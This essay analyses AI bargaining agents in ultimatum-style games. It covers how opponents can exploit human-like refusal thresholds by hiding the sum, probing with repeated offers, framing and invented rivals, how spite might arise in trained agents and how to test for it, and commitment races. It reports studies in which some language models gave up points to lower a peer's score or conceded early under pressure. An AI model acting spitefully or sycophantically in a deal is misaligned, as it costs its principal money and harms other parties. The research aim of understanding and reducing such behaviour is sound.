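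Steering requires access to the model's internals, which people running an open model have but customers of a commercial one usually do not. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, is a more permanent alternative. The examples could come from a formula instead of people, which would avoid the distortions that Treiman and colleagues found.

Suppose an operator wants an agent with an envy weight of 0.5 and no guilt. If all the training examples came from the ordinary game, the agent could memorise that game's threshold of 25 points out of 100. The operator should therefore include games where refusing gives the agent 20 or 40 points and the proposer nothing, for which the thresholds are 35 and 45. She could then test the agent on a payoff it hadn't seen in training. If refusing gives it 30 points, an agent that has learned the preference should refuse 39 and accept 41. For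 a principal who cares only about money, the same method works with an envy weight of zero.

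## How an opponent can exploit a human-like threshold

A policy is exploitable if an opponent who knows it can gain by treating the agent worse than the agent considers fair. If an agent considers an even split of 100 points fair but will accept 30, the opponent can offer 30 and keep 70, which is 20 more than its fair share. An opponent can exploit an agent that copies people by up to the difference between what the agent considers fair and the least it will accept.

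A bad result for the agent can mean less than a fair share, less than another policy would have earned, or nothing because the deal failed. If a proposer would never have paid more than 30, an agent that accepts 30 gets an unfair share, but no other policy would have earned it more. An agent that refuses the same offer gets nothing, when a lower threshold would have earned it 30. In an ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer also loses money when a deal fails, so he hasn't exploited the agent. But he may profit from the failure if he has somebody else to deal with.

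### What a predicting proposer gains

Suppose four types of responder are equally common in a large population. Their minimum acceptable offers are 0, 20, 30 and 50 points out of 100. A proposer who cares only about his own earnings and can't tell them apart has to make them all the same offer. If he offers nothing, only the most lenient type accepts, and he earns 25 on average. Offering 20 earns him 80 half the time, or 40 on average, and offering 30 earns him 70 three times in four, or 52.5 on average. Everyone accepts 50, but that leaves him with only 50, so he offers 30.

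A predicting proposer offers each responder exactly her threshold and keeps 100, 80, 70 or 50 points, for an average of 75.

| Player | Earns when the proposer can't tell responders apart | Earns when the proposer predicts thresholds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responder with threshold 0 | 30 | 0 | −30 |
| Responder with threshold 20 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Responder with threshold 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
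| Responder with threshold 50 | 0 (refuses) | 50 | +50 |
| Average responder | 22.5 | 25 | +2.5 |
| Proposer | 52.5 | 75 | +22.5 |

When the proposer can predict each responder's threshold, the strictest responders no longer refuse his offers. This raises average combined earnings by 25 points, nearly all of which goes to the proposer. Responders also gain slightly on average, but only because the strict ones no longer lose their deals. Lenient responders earn less because the proposer, who used to offer them 30 in case they were stricter, can now predict that they will accept less.

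If everyone with a threshold of 30 raised it to 50, a proposer who couldn't tell responders apart would offer half to everybody, because he would earn 50 that way and only 40 on average by offering 20. The lenient responders would then get 50 without refusing anything. A proposer who could predict each responder's threshold would still offer them only 0 or 20, so other people's strictness protects lenient responders only while proposers can't tell them apart.

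The small average gain for responders depends on the numbers in the example. In Fehr and Schmidt's four-type mix, a selfish proposer who could predict each responder's threshold would earn 78% of the sum instead of 60%. Responders would get 22% on average instead of 30%, and only the strictest tenth of them would gain.

Croson (1996), in *Information in Ultimatum Games*, draws the same distinction between proposers. One who knows the responder's exact threshold should never be refused, while one who knows only how thresholds vary across people will sometimes be refused. Most human proposers are in the second position. Cooper and Kagel (2013), in their survey *Other-Regarding Preferences*, report that real people refuse often enough that a proposer earns most by offering about 40% to 45% of the sum. Yet Fehr and Fischbacher measured an average threshold of only about 30% in private games.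 An agent that copied this threshold could expect 40 points or more from a proposer who took it for an ordinary person, but only 30 from one who could read its policy.

Song and colleagues suggest that an AI could infer thresholds from past actions, reputation scores or signs of emotion. Real predictions will contain errors, which help the responder a little. Suppose a proposer estimates a threshold of 30, and the true threshold is equally likely to be 20, 30 or 40. Offering 30 would earn him 46.7 on average, because a third of responders would refuse. Offering 40 would earn him 60 for certain. He therefore offers 40, and the average responder gets 10 points more than her minimum.

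An opponent who can accurately predict an agent's threshold can offer exactly that amount and no more. This isn't necessarily bad for the agent. In Poulsen and Tan's (2007) *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game*, proposers could look up the responder's minimum for free before making an offer. In theory, proposers should look and then offer exactly the minimum, so a responder who expects this should demand most of the money. More and more proposers did look as the experiment went on. A responder who can choose her minimum would therefore want proposers to see it. But an agent with a human-like threshold has copied its minimum from people who mostly faced proposers unable to see theirs.

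Whether an agent gains from an offer at its threshold depends on whose interests count. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a responder with an envy weight of 0.5 is indifferent between refusing and accepting 25%. A proposer who predicts this and offers 25% leaves the responder no better off, by her own preferences, than if they had never met. If her principal cares only about money, he is 25 points better off. An agent's envy can therefore benefit its principal even when the agent gains nothing from the deal.

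### Hiding the size of the sum

A threshold set as a share of the total works only if the agent knows the total. In most real deals it doesn't, because a seller rarely knows the most a buyer would pay and a buyer rarely knows the seller's costs.

Croson had 111 pairs of students at Harvard play a single ultimatum game over $10. Only some responders knew the size of the sum. Proposers made their offers either in dollars or as a percentage. Afterwards, responders stated the lowest offer they would have accepted.

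| Form of offer | Does the responder know the sum? | Mean offer | Offers refused | Mean stated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | Yes | $4.50 | 7% | $2.11 |
| Dollars | No | $3.57 | 4% | $1.68 |
| Percentage | Yes | $4.20 | 21% | $3.23 |
| Percentage | No | $3.92 | 3% | $1.50 |

Hiding the sum reduced the average dollar offer by 93 cents without causing more refusals, although the refusal rates of 7% and 4% reflect only two people and one person. Responders who saw a dollar offer without knowing the sum guessed a sum of $7.46 on average, excluding one who guessed $50. An offer of $3.57 was 48% of that average guess but only 36% of the real sum. Responders guessed after seeing the offer, so a low offer may have made them think the sum was smaller and the offer fairer.

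Croson also describes an experiment by Rapoport and colleagues in which responders knew the range of possible sums but not the actual sum. As the researchers widened the range while keeping its average the same, proposers offered less and responders accepted those smaller offers more often.

*Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed* (Huang, Kessler and Niederle, 2023) shows in more detail how proposers use this advantage. In its experiment, 374 people traded as buyers and sellers for 30 rounds, with a new randomly chosen partner each time. The good was worth 70 or 90 units to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30 to supply. The buyer named a price, and the seller could accept or reject it.

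Suppose a good costs the seller 10. If it is worth 70 to the buyer, the two have 60 units to share, and a price of 40 splits them evenly. If it is worth 90, they have 80 units to share, and the even price is 50. A buyer who values the good at 90 can offer 40 and look fair to a seller who believes the value is 70. The seller then earns 30 units, which is only 37.5% of the 80.

Buyers did roughly this. In the last ten rounds, those with the higher value offered 6.8 units less when the seller couldn't see that value, which brought their offers close to those of buyers with the lower value. Sellers' share of the possible gains fell from 39.0% to 34.5%, and buyers' share rose from 49.2% to 54.9%. The average gap between the two shares, counting refusals and deals that favoured the seller as zero, rose from 10 to 21 percentage points. Sellers refused 10.6% of offers, about the same as the 11.8%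 they refused before.

The sellers were also too trusting. When Huang and colleagues paid them for correctly judging who had made each offer, they attributed too many of the low offers to buyers with the lower value. Huang and colleagues suspect that people who dislike unfairness prefer to believe they have been treated fairly, because that makes it easier to accept the money. An agent that had learned from such people might make the same mistake.

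Güth, Huck and Ockenfels (1996), in *Two-level ultimatum bargaining with incomplete information*, found a three-player version of the same trick. One player offered an amount to two others, who then played an ultimatum game to divide it. Only the first player knew whether the original sum was large or small. Most first players with the large sum offered two thirds of the small one, which is what the other two would have received together if the small sum had been split equally among all three.

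An agent could protect itself by always assuming the largest plausible total, but it would lose some deals. In the example where the seller's cost is 10, a seller who refuses any price below 50 earns 40 units per sale, while one who accepts 40 earns 30. The stricter seller earns more overall only if more than three quarters of buyers pay 50. If half the buyers have the higher value and always pay, more than half of the others must also agree to a price that gives the seller two thirds of the gains. If they tend to refuse, accepting 40 may be the better policy.

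### Probing with repeated offers

An opponent who doesn't know an agent's threshold can look for it. If the agent has a fixed threshold of 30 points out of 100, a repeat proposer can start by offering 50 and offer 5 points less each time. The agent accepts 50, 45, 40, 35 and 30, then refuses 25. Over those six deals the proposer earns 300 points, the same as if he had offered half every time. From then on he can offer 30 and earn 20 points more per deal than he would from an even split.

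A proposer who starts with low offers and raises them loses more if each refusal ends a deal. If he offers 10, 15, 20 and 25, he loses four deals before the agent accepts 30, and then needs ten deals at 30 to recover the 200 points he could have earned with even splits. If he can make another offer after each refusal, or practise on a copy of the agent, he loses almost nothing by searching for the threshold.

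An opponent may not need to experiment if he can see past deals. *Information in Repeated Ultimatum Game with Unknown Pie Size* (Lee and Lau, 2013) studied repeated games in which only the proposer knew the sum being divided, but both players could see the history. A model based on what players had already seen predicted their behaviour with an average error within 5% of the sum.

The agent can do better by taking the next offer into account. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) analyses a game in which a proposer whose offer is refused can make a better one. In theory, the responder should keep refusing until the proposer is left with the smallest possible amount, because the proposer would always rather improve the offer than get nothing. Repeated offers therefore help a responder who knows that more are coming but hurt one who accepts the first offer above a fixed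 threshold.

An agent could also draw a new threshold for each offer, so that an opponent can learn only how often it uses each threshold. If it drew from 0, 20, 30 and 50 with equal probability, a proposer would settle on offering 30, and the agent would earn 22.5 on average because it would refuse some of those offers. With a fixed threshold of 30, it would get 30. Randomness helps only if the agent refuses low offers often enough to make them unprofitable, and an agent that copies people's refusal rates may not.

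### Appealing to a convenient standard of fairness

Players can disagree about what counts as an equal split. *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs* (Kim, Moser and Kagel, 1996) reports an experiment in which players divided 100 chips that were worth three times as much to one of them as to the other. Suppose a chip is worth 3 cents to the proposer and 1 cent to the responder. Splitting the chips equally gives the proposer $1.50 and the responder 50 cents. Splitting the money equally gives each of them 75 cents, but the responder must get 75 of the chips. A proposer with the more valuable chips can call 50 chips each a fair division, while one with the less valuable chips can insist on equal money. Offers in the experiment generally reflected whichever definition suited the proposer.

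An agent that refuses anything below 30% could accept 50% of the chips but receive only 25% of the money if its chips are worth less than the opponent's. The opponent can do this without changing the agent's threshold, by choosing what the agent measures.

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) point out that proposers lose this freedom once responders can compare offers and a common norm develops. If all the other proposers made low offers, the norm would be low too, but Bohnet and Zeckhauser think large groups of strangers are unlikely to collude successfully. Proposers running copies of the same software might all make low offers without coordinating, since their offers would already be alike. An agent that based its idea of fairness on recent offers could then become more lenient with every low offer it saw.

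Proposers can also claim to deserve more. *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) describes an experiment in which participants bid for their roles, and proposers paid about twice as much as responders. Hardly anyone split the money equally, and responders usually got around a third. An opponent could try to get a human-like agent to accept a similarly small share by exaggerating its own investment.

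Human responders are more forgiving when an unfair offer seems unintentional, as Kim and colleagues confirmed, and proposers can take advantage of that too. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, sellers with high costs were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given offer if the buyer didn't know their costs. Buyers never earned more by knowing the seller's costs, and they earned less when the seller was fully informed. Güth and Kocher describe another experiment in which proposers could choose not to learn the responder's payoff. They profited from their ignorance because responders accepted almost everything. A company dealing with an AI agent might likewise avoid finding out what a deal is worth to the agent's principal.

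Even the wording and size of an offer can change what people accept. In Croson's experiment, responders who knew the sum stated a minimum of $2.11 when the offer was in dollars and $3.23 when it was a percentage. An opponent would gain by always quoting dollars to an agent with the same habit. Cooper and Kagel describe an experiment by Andersen and colleagues in which responders refused only one of 24 offers at the highest stakes, although more than three quarters of proposers had offered less than 20%. If an agent copied this pattern, an opponent could pay it less by combining small deals into a large one. Suppose the agent requires 30% of a $100 deal but only 10% of a $10,000 deal. An opponent with a hundred $100 deals would pay at least $3,000 to settle them separately, but could pay as little as $1,000 for the package.

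A fixed threshold would avoid several of these problems because it doesn't depend on intentions, wording or stakes. But an opponent can find it more easily by probing, and it still depends on the agent measuring the right quantity.

### Provoking a refusal that helps a rival

Güth and Kocher explain that when several responders compete for one deal, the one with the lowest threshold gets it. An opponent can then use an agent's strictness to benefit a rival.

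Suppose a company has promised its usual supplier the first chance at a contract that would bring the two of them $100 in profit. The supplier's agent refuses anything below $30, while a rival supplier would accept $10. If the company knows this, it can offer the agent $29, which keeps its promise and lets it say that the offer was close to acceptable. The agent refuses, and the company gives the contract to the rival and keeps $90, when it could have kept at most $70 by dealing with the agent. The supplier loses the $29 it was offered, and its refusal punishes nobody.

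An agent that imitated people perfectly might be less vulnerable here than one with a fixed cut-off, because people refuse less often when another responder may take the deal. The agent would need to know about the rival to make the same adjustment, so an opponent has a reason to keep the rival secret. If the agent lowers its threshold whenever it believes it has a rival, an opponent can invent one to get a better price.

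### Bargaining between AI agents

Fairness seems to influence how some AI agents trade with each other, although this doesn't always mean one exploits the other. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, had pairs of agents divide 100 units each of two goods. They tested two of Meta's smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout. In the basic version, one agent valued each unit of good A at 2 points and each unit of good B at 1, while the other had the opposite values. Together they would earn the maximum of 400 points if each took all of the good it preferred, but only 300, or 75% of the maximum, if they split both goods evenly.

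When the agents negotiated in ordinary conversation, their successful deals averaged about 75% and 76% of the maximum. A required message format raised this to between 76% and 84%. The researchers interpret the pattern as a sign that the agents tended to settle for fair-looking splits and concede too early.

The percentages alone can't establish this, because giving everything to one agent would also produce 300 points. But in two of the conversations Albayaydh and Zhao quote, an agent ended up with exactly half of the 200 units, split 60 and 40 between the two goods in one case and 57 and 43 in the other. This suggests that the agents were aiming for equal quantities. They lost points in these games by missing a trade that would have helped both sides, so neither had necessarily exploited the other.

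An opponent could exploit the same habit in a different market. If both sides valued each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1, the opponent could propose taking all of A and leaving the agent all of B. Each side would get 100 units, but the opponent would get 200 points and the agent 100. Albayaydh and Zhao didn't test an opponent that tried this.

They also discuss a weakness that has little to do with fairness. Training on human feedback can make a model inclined to agree with whoever it is talking to, so it may concede early or accept the other side's description of the deal. An opponent could then get a low price by being persistent or persuasive, without learning the agent's threshold. A stricter threshold would help only if the agent kept to it under pressure.

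### Lower and higher thresholds

An opponent can reduce what an agent earns from its threshold by hiding the sum, probing, or appealing to a convenient standard. But if the agent has no threshold, the opponent can offer next to nothing without using any of these tactics, so they are not a reason to accept every offer.

The agent could instead raise its threshold to 50, which closes the gap between what it considers fair and what it will accept. This works against a predicting proposer who will offer whatever he has to. But if the proposer insists on keeping at least 60, the two demands add up to 110 and both sides get nothing. Suppose a fifth of predicting proposers insist on 60 and the rest will accept any positive amount. A threshold of 50 then earns the agent 40 on average, the same as a threshold of 40, which never loses a deal. If more than a fifth insist on 60, the lower threshold earns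 more, even though every predicting proposer can take advantage of it. A threshold of 50 also loses every deal with proposers who can't predict it and offer less.

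## When refusing an offer is spiteful

An agent that refuses 20 points out of 100 may be trying to get its principal better offers later, or it may want the proposer to lose 80. The principal loses 20 in both cases, but an agent that wants proposers to lose will keep giving up points to hurt them even when this can't benefit its principal.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate what other agents want. This excludes instrumental punishment, where an agent harms another because it expects better behaviour in return. Because the motive need only arise under some conditions, the definition includes spite towards particular groups and vengefulness, the wish to harm those who have wronged the agent or broken a norm. They worry mostly about conflicts between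 very powerful AI systems, because an agent that values its opponent's losses has less reason to avoid a destructive fight, but their definition applies equally to a $100 deal.

### Envy and spite can produce the same threshold

Suppose a responder values each point the proposer loses at k points of her own. Her utility is then x − ky, where x is her payoff and y is the proposer's. She accepts a share s when s − k(1 − s) is at least 0, so her threshold is k/(1 + k). With k = 1/3, she refuses anything under 25%. A responder with Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion and an envy weight of 0.5 has the same threshold.

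Inequity aversion and spite have more in common than the threshold. While a player is behind, inequity aversion with envy weight *a* ranks outcomes exactly as spite does with *k* = *a*/(1 + *a*), so an experiment cannot distinguish them if the responder is never ahead. Envy even comes close to meeting the definition of spite, because it makes the other player's loss attractive when the envious player is behind.

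Spiteful and inequity-averse responders behave differently once they are ahead. Suppose the responder has 60 points, the other player has 40, and she can give up 5 to destroy 20 of his. With k = 1/3, a spiteful responder does so, because his loss is worth 6.7 points to her. An inequity-averse responder keeps her 5 points because she doesn't want to widen the gap.

Brañas-Garza, Espín and colleagues (2014), in *Fair and unfair punishers coexist in the Ultimatum Game*, looked for this difference in 754 city residents and 623 students. Participants said which splits of €20 they would accept, and also divided €20 with someone who couldn't refuse. Among those who refused every unequal offer, 70% of the residents and 72% of the students gave half to the person who couldn't refuse, while 17% of the residents and 15% of the students gave nothing.

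People who refuse unequal offers and give nothing themselves may be envious rather than spiteful, although Brañas-Garza and colleagues treat this pattern as an unequivocal sign of spite. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a player gives nothing if their guilt weight is below 0.5, and refuses €8 out of €20 if their envy weight is above 2. Someone with both weights would fit the pattern without ever paying to increase a lead. The 15% to 17% is therefore better taken as an upper limit on general spite among these strict responders. It excludes vengeful people, who may share equally and still want to hurt anyone who doesn't.

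*Short- and long-run goals in ultimatum bargaining* (Espín, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2015), by the same four researchers, reports a related pattern among 713 people in Granada. The researchers used hypothetical choices, such as €5 today or a larger amount tomorrow, to measure impatience. Compared with the most patient people, the most impatient demanded 5.8 percentage points more as responders but offered 4.4 points less as proposers. If they refused offers out of concern for fairness, they should have offered more.

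To check whether impatient people were just bad at the game, Espín and colleagues calculated what each person would earn on average against everyone else. Impatient people would earn about as much as patient ones, but their partners would earn 3.7 percentage points less. The researchers conclude that impatience goes with spite. But the effects are small, the study is only correlational, and strong envy with weak guilt would again explain both the low offers and the high demands.

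### Tests that separate the motives

The table shows how changing one feature of the game should affect refusals of a low offer. The last row covers a different choice, where a responder who is already ahead can pay to reduce the other player's payoff.

| Change | Instrumental punishment | Inequity aversion | Vengefulness | General spite | Error or fixed habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will learn of the refusal | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
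| There are no later games | Falls | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| The proposer had no choice | Falls | Same | Falls | Same | Same |
| Refusing doesn't hurt the proposer | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Refusing costs the responder more | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| The responder is ahead | Pays only to improve later behaviour | Never pays | Pays only if wronged | Pays if it is cheap enough | Pays at random, if at all |

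A tester can charge a fee for refusing while keeping everything else the same. Suppose a responder with an envy weight of 0.5 is offered 20 out of 100. Accepting gives her a utility of 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10. If she refuses, she loses the fee f and ends up f points behind the proposer, so her utility is −f − 0.5f = −1.5f. She therefore accepts once the fee exceeds about 6.7 points. The spiteful responder with k = 1/3 starts accepting at the same fee, while a responder acting out of habit would keep refusing however large the fee was.

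Commitment complicates the tests for privacy and finality. If an operator has locked in a minimum to win better offers, its agent will refuse anything lower even in a private, final game, so from outside it looks the same as a spiteful agent. One clue is whether the operator publishes the minimum, because a secret minimum cannot change any offer. Another is whether the agent would still refuse if it could choose a new rule for private games only.

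People refuse unfair offers less often under most of these changes, but they still refuse some, for example when the proposer had no choice or lost nothing by a refusal. They therefore probably refuse for a mixture of reasons, and what an agent inherits from them depends on how it copies them.

An agent with a fixed 25% cut-off refuses an offer of 20 points in all circumstances, including in private, in a final game, after a coin flip, when the proposer loses nothing, and when refusing carries a fee of 50. It refuses out of habit, not spite, because it has no preference about the proposer's payoff, but its principal loses as much money as she would with a spiteful agent.

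If an agent imitates the distribution of human refusals and its data record only the size of each offer, it will behave on average as if circumstances didn't matter. If the data also record who chose the split and who could find out, its refusals should vary with those circumstances as people's do. Judging by Güney and Newell's results, it would still refuse many unfair splits chosen by a coin flip, even though nobody was to blame. It would also reproduce any spite in the sample. A tester would need many trials under each condition to see this, because an agent that draws a new threshold each time has no single motive.

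An agent that has learned a Fehr-Schmidt preference refuses low offers even when the refusal is private, the game is the last one, or a coin flip set the offer. It accepts them when refusing can't hurt the proposer or when the fee for refusing is high enough. Fehr and Schmidt assume that the guilt weight, which measures dislike of being ahead, is never negative, but a trained model could learn a negative one. The agent would then pay to extend a lead, and ordinary low offers wouldn't reveal this because the agent is behind in those.

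In *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) came closest to running such a test on language models. They asked eight models to choose among four options, each of which set a score for the model and a score for a peer. In one version, option A gave 5 points to the model and 7 to the peer, B gave 4 and 1, C gave 2 and −2, and D gave −1 and −6. They then told the model whether it was ahead or behind, and later what the peer had supposedly chosen. Llama 4 Maverick moved towards options that penalised the peer, even when this lowered its own score. In one conversation, a Qwen3 model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score after the opponent made an aggressive move.

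Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 as ethically rigid because they always chose B and gave ethical reasons. Yet in the version above, A is better for both players, and choosing B leaves the peer six points worse off. The prompts also presented the task as a scored evaluation and reported who was leading, so a model might well have inferred that it was supposed to win. Lowering the peer's score would then be a means of winning. A cleaner test of spite would be to tell the models that only their own points count and see whether they still give up points to lower the peer's score.

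### How training could produce spite

Macé and colleagues think spite could arise in trained systems in four ways, including as a commitment device. If other agents in training can tell that an agent will take heavy losses to hurt them, they give in more often, and training reinforces the agent's spiteful preference. This is Frank's theory of temper with training in place of evolution. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton study the evolutionary version formally in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*.

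Training can also reward spite directly, even when no one observes the refusal. Suppose a developer scores a responder by its own points minus the proposer's. Accepting 20 points out of 100 then scores −60 and refusing scores 0, so the agent learns to refuse any offer below half. Selecting the agent that ranks first has a similar effect, because an agent can improve its rank by hurting the others.

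The third route is imitation of people who retaliate when it doesn't benefit them, such as those who refuse offers more often when they think they are training an AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that people tend to mistake negotiations for zero-sum contests, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. A model could also learn this mistake.

Finally, a useful habit of punishing could generalise badly. Suppose agents in training all behave well because each threatens a ruinous punishment. No agent ever triggers the punishment, so training never corrects its severity. After deployment, someone makes a low offer by mistake and an agent carries out its threat in full. Macé and colleagues also suggest that an intrinsic wish to punish may be simpler to learn than working out which punishments deter.

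The evidence for this is thin. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) found that standard multi-agent reinforcement learning made language models opportunistic enough to exploit even advanced commercial models. But an opportunistic responder is self-interested and would take the 20 points. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes models that adopted malicious personas after further training on narrow examples of bad behaviour, so bad generalisation is at least plausible. The organisation had also studied whether training on constant-sum games leads to spite, but had not yet published the results.

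Macé and colleagues propose remedies based on these mechanisms. Developers could select agents by their absolute scores, replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, tell human demonstrators when not to retaliate, and filter the data. They could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalise spiteful behaviour in them.

Switching a bargaining agent to absolute scores is easy, because accepting 20 then scores 20 and refusing scores 0. Another proposal, rewarding an agent for benefiting others, needs more care. If the responder gets any credit for the proposer's points, accepting always scores higher than refusing in a single game, so the responder no longer has a threshold below which it refuses. Removing zero-sum games may also have a drawback, since *SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on such games to improve reasoning. Macé and colleagues accept that developers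 will want proof that the changes they propose don't make models less competitive.

### Fair offers that depend on spite

Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, show that spite can make offers fairer, so a developer may not be able to notice it from its results. In their simplified ultimatum game, a proposer offers either half or 10%. Three of the four strategies, reasonable, fair and lenient, come from the model by Nowak and his co-authors. The fourth offers 10% and refuses 10%. Forber and Smead call it spiteful because it minimises the other player's payoff in both roles.

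Spite normally dies out in this game, but it can survive under negative assortment, where players meet players unlike themselves more often than chance would predict. A responder who refuses 10 points out of 100 loses 10, while the proposer loses 90. If the extra chance of meeting a different type is above 10/90, or one ninth, spiteful players can invade a population that makes and accepts low offers. Fair offers spread because spiteful players gain no such advantage from refusing half, since they would lose as much as the proposer.

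The table shows where 10,000 simulated populations ended up from random starting points.

| Extra chance of meeting a different type | Low offers, all accepted | Fair offers only | Mix of spiteful and lenient players | Fair offers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| 0.10 | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| 0.30 | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

At an assortment level of 0.15, fair offers are twice as common as without assortment, but the most common outcome is still a mixed population. By Forber and Smead's formula, about 54% of players in that population are spiteful, and roughly a quarter of all deals fail. Their refusals don't enforce a norm of fairness, because low offers are common there. When the model included random mutations, fair offers almost vanished without assortment and survived only alongside spite.

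Small groups create some negative assortment because no player meets itself. With N players, the extra chance of meeting the other type is 1/(N − 1), which exceeds one ninth when there are fewer than ten players. Huck and Oechssler's formula gives the same limit for an offer of 10%. A developer who trained eight bargaining agents against one another and kept the top scorers could unintentionally select for spite. If she measured only the offers, she might conclude that the agents had learned to be fair. She would also need to check how many deals failed, and whether the agents that refused low offers also made them.

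### Would a less spiteful agent get worse deals?

Macé and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to removing spite, which is that competitors may offer worse deals to an AI they see as less spiteful. They expect the effect to be small, because opponents may not know what determines the agent's preferences or may have already committed to their own policies. They also expect reducing spite to matter most for AIs that have ended up with goals their developers didn't want, and people have little reason to mind if such an AI gets worse deals. On balance, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

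The reply about ignorance fails when policies are public. Suppose a spiteful agent with k = 2/3, whose threshold is 40%, is retrained to accept every offer. If the usual offer is 20%, the agent earns less after retraining when visibility exceeds one third, as in the earlier comparison of these two policies. Proposers who can practise on a copy of the agent may easily raise visibility above that level.

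The point about prior commitments is stronger. A proposer who has bound himself to offer 20 will do so whether or not the agent is spiteful, so spite only loses the deal. But a proposer who can easily test each agent has good reason to do that before binding himself. The argument about AIs with unwanted goals doesn't help a customer whose perfectly obedient agent has become easier to exploit.

A better answer to the objection, when the agent's policy is public, is that a proposer cares about what the agent will refuse, not why. An operator can remove the spite and keep a published 40% minimum that software enforces. The agent still gets 40% from an informed proposer, and it has no inclination to hurt anyone in its other dealings. So the objection is a good argument against retraining an agent to accept every offer, but a weak one against removing its spite.

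Spite keeps an advantage only when opponents can recognise an agent's general character but can't verify a specific rule, or when the rule doesn't cover a dispute. Even then, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* considers vengefulness a crude way to punish bad behaviour, and prefers punishments calibrated to avoid unnecessary losses. Macé and colleagues also want agents to punish sometimes, but admit that nobody yet has a good test for whether a particular punishment was spiteful. This makes it hard to train out spite without training out punishment too.

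### A final, private offer of 20

Suppose an agent is offered $20 out of $100. The proposer knew nothing about the agent's threshold, nobody will hear of the outcome, and no later deal depends on it. Accepting earns the principal $20, while refusing earns her nothing, costs the proposer $80 and deters nobody. A responder with k above 0.25 refuses anyway, because they value the proposer's loss at more than $20. An agent that refuses for that reason gives up its principal's $20 out of spite, while one that refuses because of a fixed cut-off is applying a rule where it has no use.

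Refusing could still be justified if the refusal might not stay private. The company in the earlier example owns a thousand copies and gains $20,000 if news of one refusal spreads, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a leak would cover the $20 cost of refusing. A principal who would gain only $20, on a single later deal, would break even only if a leak were certain.

The agent may also be unable to tell private deals from public ones. Suppose proposers know its threshold in 60% of deals and offer $20 in the rest. A 40% minimum in every deal earns $24 on average, compared with $20 for a 20% minimum, so the higher minimum is more profitable even though it loses this deal. An agent that could reliably tell the two kinds of deal apart would average $32 by holding out for $40 in public and accepting $20 in private.

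The principal may also not want the money on those terms. People turn down insulting offers when their own $20 is at stake, and she is entitled to do the same through an agent if she has told it to and knows what refusing will cost her.

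## Commitment races between agents with incompatible demands

Publishing a minimum that software enforces gets an agent better offers only if the other side can still adjust. The other side may also have locked in a minimum with software. If each agent's minimum is 60 points out of 100, no split satisfies both, and neither can give way.

### Why agents might bind themselves too early

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents could end up committed to incompatible demands by sensibly pursuing their own interests. He considers agents he calls consequentialists, which choose only by expected consequences and ignore how their options came about. When another agent has bound itself to an outrageous demand, a consequentialist gives in if that would leave it better off than refusing, unless the damage to its reputation would be too great.

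An agent that yields like this rewards anyone who commits before it does. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other driver can now only swerve or crash. A consequentialist that understands this will want to commit early. It will also want to avoid learning about other agents' commitments until it has made its own, since it would yield to whatever it found. Which agent counts as first therefore depends more on what each knew when it chose than on when it chose.

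The longer an agent studies its situation, the more likely it is to learn of a commitment it will have to yield to. Kokotajlo expects agents to weigh this risk against the value of understanding more, but to commit sooner than would be best for them collectively. If two agents commit early, each unaware of the other's commitment, they may lock in demands that cannot both be met.

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI can bind itself more thoroughly than a person by altering its own code, and can more easily prove that it has done so. It may also be harder to retaliate against and have less reason to worry about its reputation. He mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which was harmless because she couldn't make herself do it. He isn't certain that commitment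 races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

The argument depends heavily on agents yielding to whoever commits first. An agent with a refusal threshold rejects some ultimatums even when accepting would earn it more, so others gain less by committing before it does. The size of this reduction depends on the threshold.

### What the race costs

Suppose two agents have 100 points to divide, and each secretly locks in a demand of 40 or 60. If both demand 40, they share the remainder and get 50 each. If one demands 40 and the other 60, both get what they asked for. If both demand 60, they get nothing.

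Let p be the probability that an agent demands 60. In the symmetric equilibrium, both demands must earn the same on average:

50(1 − p) + 40p = 60(1 − p), which gives p = 0.2.

Both agents demand 60 in 4% of meetings (0.2 × 0.2), and each earns 48 points on average. The table also includes a version with more extreme demands. The last two columns show what the agents earn if one locks in the high demand and the other sees it before choosing.

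| Possible demands | Chance that an agent demands the higher amount | Meetings that fail | Average earnings of each agent | Earnings of an agent seen to bind itself first | Earnings of the agent that yields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 | 60 | 40 |
| 20 or 80 | 60% | 36% | 32 | 80 | 20 |

An agent that commits without looking earns 48, while one that looks first and yields earns 40. So neither agent wants to look, although both would earn 50 if they could agree to split the points evenly. If the two possible demands are 50 − d and 50 + d, p is d/50 and the failure rate is p². Tripling d from 10 to 30 therefore makes failures nine times as common.

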